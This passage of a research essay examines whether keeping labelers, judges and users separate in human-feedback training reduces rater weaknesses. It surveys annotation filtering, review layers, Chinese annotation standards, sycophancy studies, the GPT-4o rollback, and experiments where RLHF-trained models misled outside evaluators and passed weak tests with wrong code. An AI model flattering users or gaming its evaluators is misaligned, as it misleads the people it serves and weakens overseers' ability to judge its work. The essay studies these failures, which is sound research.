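Higher agreement after filtering is weaker evidence of quality than it looks. In HelpSteer2, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during collection and then to 0.791 after the final filter, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. Some of this improvement was real, because the researchers clarified confusing guidelines, but some follows automatically from selecting annotations that agree. If five people flip coins to decide whether an answer is good or bad, at least three coins must match, so keeping only three matching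 verdicts gives perfect agreement even though every verdict was random.

The filter also strengthens whichever opinion is more common. Suppose an answer with invented citations deserves a 1, but 70% of the raters in a pool trust citations and give it a 4, while the rest check the sources and give it a 1. The average rating across the pool is 3.1, which at least suggests a problem. But if five raters from the pool rate the answer independently, three or more of them will trust the citations about 84% of the time. The filter then keeps three 4s and discards any rating of 1 as an outlier. If 70% of raters had checked the sources, the filter would have kept three correct ratings equally often.

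Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to direct comparisons between answers in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They discarded samples when the three remaining opinions still differed widely, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. These two cases call for different treatment. A real difference in taste is information about users, and on Coyne's authority view the minority has a right to be counted. A missed flaw is a reason to examine the answer more closely, since the dissenter may be the only one who found it.

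Filtering within one pool also leaves in place any habits the whole pool shares. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's raters tended to express clear preferences, while Translated's more often found one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the answers differed less. HelpSteer2's preference labels support the second explanation, because they are similarly mild even though Scale AI supplied the raters.

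### Layers of review

Vendors often check work in layers. A worker writes or rates an answer, a reviewer corrects it or sends it back, and an auditor examines a sample of what the reviewer has approved. Usually the reviewer sees what the worker did, and the auditor sees what both of them did. In HelpSteer2, every annotation went through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks.

A review provides less independent evidence than a second rating, because the reviewer starts from someone else's verdict and approving it is usually quicker than working out a new one. Reviewers are still useful for catching guideline violations, which are easier to spot in finished work than subtle factual errors are.

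CheemsBench combines independent labeling with review. Its 29 full-time annotators each complete about 40 three-answer comparisons a day. Two people label each prompt without seeing each other's choices, and their labels must agree at least 90% of the time. When their labels differ, they discuss the case and try to settle it by the written guidelines instead of personal judgment. Serious disagreements go first to the team that delivers the data, then to the operations team, and finally to the algorithm developers.

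This order preserves the most useful part of blinding. Each labeler commits to an opinion before hearing the other's, so the developers learn where the two differed. The discussion can then correct a careless label. But if the guidelines reward shallow qualities, the labelers will learn to agree on those too.

The delivery team then checks 30% of the labels, the operations team independently checks another 30%, and researchers validate the results. If the two samples are independent, 49% of the labels reach the researchers without either check. Wen and colleagues made the reviews single-blind because they had too few experienced reviewers for anything stricter. They discourage reviewers from simply agreeing by mixing in items with known correct labels and by letting later teams reject work that earlier teams approved.

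Even so, about a fifth of the human comparisons conflict with the final rankings. CheemsBench handles some of this disagreement differently from HelpSteer. If raters prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, an algorithm treats all three as equally good. This keeps a trace of the disagreement, whereas removing the outlier would leave a clear winner. But one careless label can turn a real difference into a tie.

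CheemsBench also shows that a labeler and a judge can be separate but not very independent. Wen and colleagues used the benchmark's labeling protocol for the human-labeled part of their own reward model's training data. On the benchmark's public prompts, that model predicted 85.7% of human preferences correctly, 10 percentage points more than its nearest rival. On RewardBench, which other researchers built, it scored 91.9% and trailed several rivals, the best of which reached 94.3%. RewardBench is in English, which may account for some of the difference, but a model that has learned one set of guidelines also has an advantage when the judges follow them.

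### Experts, rubrics and AI graders

For difficult subjects, developers have turned from general crowdworkers to specialists. HelpSteer2 excluded coding prompts because its raters lacked the expertise to assess them. For HelpSteer3, the vendors recruited people with scientific degrees, software engineering experience or fluency in particular languages. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, despite having the strongest language models.

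Language models now do much of the routine comparing. For the training data that accompany CheemsBench, GPT-4o compared answers to 27,861 prompts, while people labeled answers to 3,260. GPT-4o's choices contradicted one another more often than the human ones did, so Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on the human labels and used it to filter GPT-4o's comparisons.

Rubrics, which some AI graders apply during training, divide the labeler's job in another way. An expert lists the criteria a good answer must meet, and the grader checks answers against them. In OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical answers, 262 physicians wrote the criteria and a language model applies them.

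An expert who writes the criteria before any answer exists cannot be swayed by an assured tone, but she also cannot penalize a flaw she did not foresee. The grader does read the answer, and it may have weaknesses of its own. GPT-4, for instance, tends to favor its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. The split therefore protects the expert's judgment, but whatever the model learns to do can still influence the grader.

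In these pipelines, people still write the criteria, the reference labels and many of the example edits. They also settle disputes and inspect samples of other people's work. People and models already share the role of judge. HelpSteer3's main results come from three benchmarks on which GPT-4 models judged the answers, with the 44 human comparisons as a check.

### China's rules on separate roles

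China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 requires providers of generative AI services to divide annotators into at least two roles, those who carry out the annotation and those who review it. One person may not do both within the same annotation task. The standard sets safety requirements for these services and took effect on November 1, 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

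The amount of review depends on what the data are for. If the annotation is meant to make a model's answers safer, at least one auditor must review and approve every item. If it teaches the model ordinary tasks, the provider must check a sample from each batch by hand. Annotators must redo the batch if the sample contains inaccurate content, and the provider must discard the batch if it contains illegal or "unhealthy" information.

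The GB/T label means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but its text says it supports the official filing and registration of AI services. CSET questions whether the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter provisions, given fierce competition among Chinese developers.

A companion standard, GB/T 45674-2025, deals with annotation alone. The 2024 draft, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) translates, goes further than the rule above and names four roles:

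- Annotators do the work and submit it for review.
- Reviewers check its quality and return poor work.
- Arbitrators make the final decision when annotators disagree or someone disputes a result.
- Supervisors oversee the process and spot-check people in the other roles.

Under the draft, nobody may hold more than one of these roles in the same annotation task.

The authorities issued the final version on April 25, 2025, and it took effect on the same day as GB/T 45654. CSET had not seen a full public copy as of October 2025, but a Chinese copy is now online under the title State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), and a reseller offers an English version for $459 (*GB/T 45674-2025*). The final text has a clause on assigning tasks where the draft had one on selecting annotators,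 so the draft's wording may not match the rule in force. This uncertainty does not affect the ban in GB/T 45654 on one person carrying out and reviewing the same task.

Both standards are meant to ensure accurate data and acceptable content, and neither addresses models that learn to exploit their raters. Under the draft, safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Having someone other than the worker review the work serves these goals because a second person may catch mistakes and forbidden material.

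It does much less to separate demonstrators, labelers and judges. The draft counts both writing example answers and ranking a model's answers as annotation, so one person could write answers in one task and rank them in another. GB/T 45654 does not require reviewers to work blind and would allow two colleagues to review each other's work on alternate tasks. The contractor who trusts confident citations could still write the demonstrations and label the comparisons, as long as someone else reviewed each job.

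## Sycophancy when the rater is, and is not, the person being agreed with

Sycophancy seems to be the weakness that separating roles should reduce most easily, because an answer that tells a user she is right pleases her more than it pleases a stranger. A labeler who took no part in the conversation should therefore have less reason to reward it. But a labeler who shares the user's mistaken belief, or finds a well-written defense of it convincing, may still rate the answer highly.

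### Early evidence from preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it. They often backed down when a user doubted a correct answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's early preference data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ was +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did and 0 if they were equal. A logistic regression then estimated a weight α for each feature:

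$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

This is the reward-model formula with the score difference split into named features. It predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped an answer win.

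Anthropic's workers rated replies to their own messages, so the regression describes people judging answers addressed to them. Sharma and colleagues also tested raters who were not the user. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers then chose between an answer that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. Five people judged each pair, and they could not look anything up.

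The outsiders usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had generated 4,096 drafts of each and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Still, these raters sometimes chose the agreeing answer even though they gained nothing from the agreement. The experiment had no comparison group of people who held the misconceptions, so it can't show how much being an outsider helped.

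A reward model can learn the same weakness. Claude 2's reward model, trained partly on HH-RLHF, usually scored an explained correction above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time. It did better when the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation. Its scores therefore depended partly on what the user seemed to want.

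### One measure for three datasets

Agreement is not always a fault, because a user who is right should be told so. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study published in October, therefore separates how agreeable an answer is from whether the agreement was appropriate. Its automated grader scores each answer from 0, a strong challenge, to 6, explicit validation, and labels the user's claim with categories such as valid, invalid or contested. The grader matched the majority of human labelers on 275 of 299 examples.

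The researchers graded 41,783 instances from three datasets: HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Meta's own Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put questions to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four answers. The researchers split each of those choices into pairs, so the table has more comparisons than instances. The gap is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

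| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Comparisons | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | The worker who rated the answers | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | The user who voted | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | Some opening prompts set in advance, the rest by the annotator | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

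Ties account for much of the difference between the datasets. Among pairs that differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. In the reward-model formula, a 59% chance of winning corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.36, compared with 0.1 for 52%. These figures don't control for answer quality, so the more agreeable answers may have won partly because they were better in other ways.

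The gaps also vary with the kind of claim the user made:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate. When they counted only inappropriate agreement, chosen answers were slightly more likely than rejected ones to contain it in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about equally likely in Community Alignment.

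### Why the datasets do not test role separation

On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored the less agreeable one. One possible explanation, though not a safe one to assume, is that the voters were judging answers about themselves and the annotators were judging answers to strangers.

That explanation does not fit how the datasets were made. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which introduced Community Alignment, reports that annotators were given some opening prompts and wrote the others. Conversations lasted two to four turns, and annotators wrote every prompt after the first turn. Many of the ratings therefore came from people judging replies to their own messages.

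HH-RLHF further complicates the explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe its workers as playing a simulated user, but the workers wrote their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena's voters did. Yet the two datasets' gaps on invalid moral claims differ by 20 points, while Community Alignment's gap is less than 6 points below HH-RLHF's. Something other than who wrote the prompt can clearly produce large differences.

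Several differences between the datasets could explain the results. Workers paid to ask for help may invent a problem, while visitors to Chatbot Arena may bring a real one. HH-RLHF had 115 annotators, while Community Alignment had 3,603, who made two-thirds of their comparisons in languages other than English. Chatbot Arena usually compares answers from two different models, whereas Community Alignment had one model write several answers expressing diverse values. Answers that differ in values may be equally agreeable, which could explain some of the ties.

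Meta also built the dataset with the best results, and three people worked on both papers. This overlap is more a reason for outside replication than for doubting the figures, because the results went in the same direction under two other automated graders.

Community Alignment could support a closer comparison. At least ten annotators rated replies to each of 2,582 prompts, and most of them can't have written the prompt themselves. Researchers could compare these ratings with the same annotators' ratings of replies to their own prompts. The topics would still differ, since few prompts set in advance are likely to describe an annotator's own disputes.

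### When people rate answers about themselves

Unlike preference datasets, experiments can control how much an assistant agrees. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Each person was randomly assigned a chatbot that either took their side or opposed it. People rated the supportive chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Those who used it were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends.

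However, the opposing chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of being condemned. The researchers also did not know who had been at fault in these conflicts.

A second experiment partly addressed both problems. It used four disputes in which Reddit users had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong. Each of the 804 participants read one dispute, imagined being the storyteller, and read an answer that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. They also rated the supportive answers about 9% higher.

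This result complicates the case for role separation, because the participants had no personal stake in the dispute. Imagining themselves in the user's place may have been enough to make agreement attractive. The two experiments used different material, so the matching figures could be a coincidence. But labelers are often asked to do something similar, guessing what a stranger wanted from an answer. A developer who separates the labeler from the user and then tells the labeler to think like the user may lose some of the benefit of separating them.

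An automated grader can also favor agreement, even though it is not the person being agreed with. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that they thought might lead a language model to reward agreement when it turned them into grading criteria. They trained a small model with criteria that either emphasized or suppressed each value. Emphasizing the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. However, the researchers had picked these values because they suspected this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

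People also choose agreeable assistants when a neutral one is available. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice had given the most useful advice.

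*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary assistant with three versions instructed to be objective and respectful, mildly sycophantic, or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing back, the objective version stuck to the truth 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

About 400 people then used one of these assistants to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one.

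In the email task, a language model also graded the quality of the final drafts without knowing which assistant had helped, and its grades did not differ significantly between assistants. The users' lower ratings of the objective assistant therefore did not correspond to measurably worse emails. But the model graded only the emails, not the feedback that users had rated, and with about 50 people per assistant, the study could have missed a modest difference.

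### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model praised users too readily, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

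OpenAI gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It presented this as an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the new reward, so the size of the effect is unknown.

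The update had passed a trial with a small group of users, who seemed to like it. ChatGPT had so many users that most people in the trial had probably contributed little or nothing to the ratings used in training, so the labelers and the judges were largely different people. This separation didn't prevent sycophancy, because everyone in both groups was rating answers addressed to themselves.

Some of OpenAI's own testers noticed that the model's behavior felt slightly off. They were closer to held-out judges, although they also judged the model by talking to it. They had not been told to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Nothing obliged OpenAI to act on their unease at the time. It weighed their unease against the positive user trial and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It then committed to blocking a release over such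 concerns even when user trials look good.

### How targets and observers see flattery

One finding from psychological research on flattery supports using outsiders as raters. Cavazza (2016), in *When political candidates “go positive”*, summarizes work by Vonk (2002) in which observers judged a flatterer less favorably than the people being flattered did. Observers get no boost to their self-esteem and feel no need to return the goodwill, so they are freer to suspect a motive. In earlier research on salespeople, observers also doubted the flatterer's sincerity more than customers did.

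As Cavazza points out, those studies had no condition without flattery. They can therefore show that flattery works less well on observers than on targets, but not whether it works on observers at all. This matters for training because optimization will discourage flattery if outsiders mark it down, but will still encourage it, only more slowly, if they merely like it less than the user does.

Cavazza and Guidetti's *Captatio Benevolentiae* added a condition in which the speaker praised people other than the raters. Italian students read a speech by a fictitious candidate who either praised his audience or did not. In the first experiment, the audience was either the students' own department or the philosophy department. The 63 participants liked the candidate most when he praised their own department and least when he praised nobody. Their liking for him when he praised the philosophy department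 fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

The second experiment used groups with less in common, students and farmers. Praise improved the candidate's image among both the group he praised and the observers, and suspicion did not explain the results. The researchers suggest that observers infer that a person who speaks well of others has good qualities himself. A labeler could make the same inference about a chatbot that is kind to somebody else.

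Chan and Sengupta argue in *Observing flattery* that when a compliment to someone else seems genuine, an observer's considered opinion of the flatterer may be positive. A chatbot has no sale to make or promotion to win, so a labeler may see little reason to doubt its sincerity. Observers are more alert when they can see flattery being rewarded, but a labeler rarely sees what a compliment achieved. In the experiments in *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023), people who saw a leader do favors for a flatterer often concluded that the leader had fallen for the flattery.

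What raters are asked may matter as much as who they are. Gordon's *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, a review of many experiments, found that ingratiation had a small effect on how people rated someone's performance and a significantly larger one on how much they liked the person. Similarly, the 500 people who chose among three assistants preferred the one that understood them but did not find its advice more useful. Flattery may therefore influence raters less when they are asked whether a claim is correct than when they are asked which answer is better, whoever they are.

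### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have had users and outsiders rate the same AI answers to see who rewards flattery more. The closest study, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), tested only outsiders. The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer each of a set of Reddit posts, in which users complained or asked for advice, in its usual manner, as a close friend and as a therapist. The close-friend answers more often endorsed the poster's view of events, while the therapist answers more often suggested another way to see them.

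The researchers then showed 94 people a post and its three answers, and used a questionnaire to ask directly about each kind of behavior, including endorsement. Two raters with clinical training had agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and the majority of lay raters missed 12 of them. Lay raters also found the three kinds of answer about equally helpful, averaging 2.73 for the usual manner, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4.

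This is discouraging for role separation, because an outsider who does not notice endorsement cannot mark it down. But the evidence is limited. The friend and the therapist differed in other ways that could have offset a dislike of endorsement. Even the trained raters agreed only moderately about what counted as endorsement, and endorsement is sometimes warranted when a poster has been treated badly.

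A direct test would start with people who bring a factual belief, a solution to a problem or a piece of their own writing. Researchers would choose cases where they can establish independently whether the person is right, and include as many who are right as wrong. For each, a model would write one answer that agrees and one that disagrees, matched in length and warmth. Four groups would then choose between them:

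- the users themselves;
- strangers who read the same conversation;
- strangers who read it and imagine being the user;
- strangers who also read a note the user wrote beforehand about what she wanted.

A comparison of users and strangers as raters would need to measure how often each group picks the correct answer, as well as how often it chooses agreement. Suppose users are right half the time, and choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time when they are right and 60% when they are wrong. They then pick the correct answer in 60% of all cases. If strangers choose agreement 65% and 45% of the time, they choose it less often but are still correct in 60% of cases. Training on their choices would reduce flattery, but it would also discourage the model from telling people they are right. If strangers instead choose agreement 80% and 45% of the time, they are correct in 67.5% of cases, which is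 an improvement over users.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. In HH-RLHF, matching the user's beliefs changed an answer's probability of being preferred by no more than about 6 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point difference between two groups takes roughly 1,600 independent comparisons per group, by the usual statistical standards. Researchers would then have to train models on each group's choices to see whether the difference persists after optimization. So far, they have studied this mostly with simulated users.

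### What an outsider does not know

Users have information that outside raters lack. Someone who asks for help with a resignation letter may have spent months deciding to quit. If the answer questions that decision, an outside rater could consider it thoughtful and honest, while the user finds it useless. If developers collect ratings only from outside raters, the model may learn to second-guess people who know their own situation.

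Outsiders often misjudge what another person feels or prefers. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that human annotators and language models saw in people's posts with what the writers said they had felt. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) had crowdworkers predict other people's preferences from descriptions of them, and they were often wrong. A labeler who judges a stranger's request has to make the same kind of guess, though a full conversation would tell the labeler more than a short profile does. Neither study tested whether an AI answer had served its user.

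More information about the user could help outside labelers judge what she wanted, but giving it to the model may increase sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before her message, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. If the user consents, a labeler could read the same profile without the model seeing it.

Developers could also ask each person only about what they are in a position to know. The user can say whether the answer dealt with her question and suited her purpose, ideally after writing down that purpose before reading the answer. A labeler with access to the sources can check whether the answer is true. OpenAI still considers users' ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it can also mean the model corrected someone who did not want to be corrected. An outsider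 who reads the conversation and checks the facts is more likely to tell these cases apart than the user who gave the rating.

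## Training experiments that test models on people outside the feedback loop

The most direct way to test whether a model has adapted to particular people is to train it on one group's feedback and have a different group judge its answers. Its lead over the model before training should shrink with the new judges if it learned the first group's quirks, but remain if it learned to exploit a weakness most people share. The lead would also remain if the answers really were better, so researchers need an independent way to check whether they are correct.

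| What the model learned | Approval from the people who trained it | Approval from strangers | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirks of particular people | Rises | Rises little or not at all | Unchanged |
| A weakness most people share | Rises | Rises about as much | Unchanged |
| To give better answers | Rises | Rises about as much | Rises |

A real model can learn some of each.

### Models that recognized their annotators

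Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for quirks in three older datasets. Crowdworkers had written the examples, so they acted more as demonstrators than as labelers. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions. For MNLI, a worker read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. A few people wrote much of the material, and one wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

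The researchers used BERT, a language model tiny by current standards. First they added each writer's ID to that writer's examples, which raised accuracy on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. Then they tested whether BERT could recognize the most productive writers from their text alone. Finally, they left some writers out of the training data, tested BERT on those writers' examples, and compared the results with those from a random split of the same size.

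| Dataset | Accuracy without and with the writer's ID | Recognition of the most productive writers (F1, where 1 is perfect) | Change in accuracy on groups of new writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2%, 56.4% | 0.8 for the top writer | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6%, 55.3% | 0.76 to 0.91 | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MNLI | 82.9%, 84.5% | Below 0.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

The last column covers five small groups of writers per dataset, and the results for the two smaller datasets are noisy. Some writers may also have written harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a left-out writer's examples into the training data and removed the same number of other examples. If the writer's questions were only harder, training on a few of them should not help much with the rest. But accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for the top writers in OpenBookQA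 and CommonsenseQA, while it barely changed in MNLI. So BERT had learned particular writers' habits in two of the three datasets. The researchers suggest that this did not happen with MNLI because it is much larger and depends less on a few people.

One proposal is to have different people write the training data and the test. The model can still learn the training writers' habits, but those habits won't inflate its test score.

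### InstructGPT's strangers

OpenAI applied the same idea to preferences when it hired held-out judges to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3. The main team preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers. Ouyang and colleagues report that the held-out judges favored InstructGPT about as often as the main team did, and by a wide margin at every model size, so the models had not simply adapted to the main team.

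The reward model results support the same conclusion. The models predicted the choices of labelers left out of training with 69.6% accuracy, only 2.8 points lower than for labelers included in training. Two members of the main team agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a new labeler's choice almost as well as a colleague could. The labelers seem to have individual quirks that are small compared with what they have in common.

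Some of what the labelers have in common may come from hiring. Coyne notes that OpenAI screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, and counted agreement below 75% against them. Everyone in the reward-model experiment came from the team chosen this way. The held-out judges had not taken the screening test, yet they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the main team did. Screening therefore can't be the only source of agreement, though the two groups may not have compared equally difficult answers.

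The labelers may agree because they share sound judgment or because they share a weakness, such as being impressed by length and confidence. Measuring correctness helps distinguish these explanations. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. When a task supplied all the necessary information, InstructGPT invented details in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This suggests sound judgment accounts for at least part of the agreement.

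The smallest InstructGPT model is an exception, because it did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of its own size, even though labelers preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. People may have preferred it for good reasons, since it followed instructions better, but its popularity with people outside the feedback loop was not evidence that it had become more truthful.

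### What individual tastes add

A newer experiment measures how much a model gains by learning one person's tastes. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people from a group of 1,500 who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, and another was a Llama model with a description of the person in its prompt. The researchers had fine-tuned a third on everyone's earlier ratings, and a fourth on the same ratings plus a code for each rater, so that it could adapt to each person.

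Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the model fitted to their individual tastes did only marginally better than the one trained on everyone's pooled ratings. All 530 participants had contributed ratings, so this is not a held-out test. But with about 1,500 contributors, each person supplied less than a tenth of a percent of the pooled data on average, so nearly everything the pooled model learned about preferences came from other people.

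The average contributor had given only about 46 ratings, so a method with more data per person might find stronger individual tastes. But shared tastes mattered most in this experiment, and not all of them were harmless. Fine-tuning made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues say that people reward these traits in short conversations but warn that the traits may do harm over time. A held-out judge who talks to the model for a few minutes is likely to reward them too.

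### Strangers who accepted more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* comes closer to a full test because the researchers knew which answers were correct. In one task, QuALITY, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens (mostly words or parts of words), picks one of two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. In the other, APPS, it writes a program to solve a problem, and automatic tests (34 on average) check whether the program works.

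The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with three different rewards. For QuALITY, one reward model learned from people who had judged similar arguments in an earlier experiment without a time limit, and a second learned from Chatbot Arena voters. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so the researchers observed how their own subjects checked programs. Because the subjects wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS.

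New evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. For QuALITY, 35 freelancers had the passage and three minutes per answer. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had started with 45 freelancers and 20 students and dismissed the careless ones, including freelancers who blindly agreed with the model.

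| Task and reward | Source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | Evaluators from an earlier experiment | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | Chatbot Arena voters | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| APPS | Two easy tests, modeled on the subjects' habits | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

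Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, while acceptance of wrong answers rose by roughly 18 to 24 percentage points. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were less accurate than random guessing.

Most evaluators made more mistakes after the models were trained. On QuALITY, 71% did with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general one, and in programming 90% did. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers, so reduced effort does not explain the mistakes. Models rewarded only for correct answers misled people much less.

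For QuALITY, the evaluators and the people the reward was based on came from different pools. The separation is weaker for programming, because the researchers modeled the reward on the habits of people from the same pool as the evaluators. But the evaluators wrote tests that the model had never seen, and its faulty programs often passed them all. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of APPS tests and every test the evaluator wrote. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their tests.

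A developer who used these evaluators as held-out judges would have seen approval rise and concluded that the models had improved. The judges were independent, worked blind and had a financial incentive to be right, but this did not make up for how little time they had.

The study did not test the trained models' answers on the people whose judgments supplied the reward. If those people had accepted 80% of the wrong answers, for example, strangers who accepted 65% would have provided some protection. The experiment shows that separation was not enough, but it does not show whether separation helped.

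### How much of this survives the dispute

In their re-examination on ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of this effect to story text missing from training. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

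The original researchers reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They say that training software often cuts long inputs short, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because people with limited time can't check a long text either. The critics answer that the judges in the earlier experiment had other information to go on, and that the original researchers never mentioned in their paper that they had withheld the passage. The critics do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

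The critique considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it has less effect on the experiment's implications for role separation. Regardless of how the models learned to argue so persuasively, their arguments worked on people who had played no part in training and had the passage on their screens. Hiring different labelers also would not have fixed the reward model, because anyone's preferences would have been a poor guide without the story.

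The programming result is harder to assess. The critics found that the training setup cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not rerun the programming experiment.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on short Python problems with weak tests, then used stricter tests to find wrong programs that had earned a reward. The share of these programs leveled off within the first few training steps and did not grow even when training lasted twice as long. The untrained model already produced the same wrong programs, so the weak tests seem to have let existing mistakes through without teaching the model new ones. No people judged the programs, so the study can't show whether they became more convincing.

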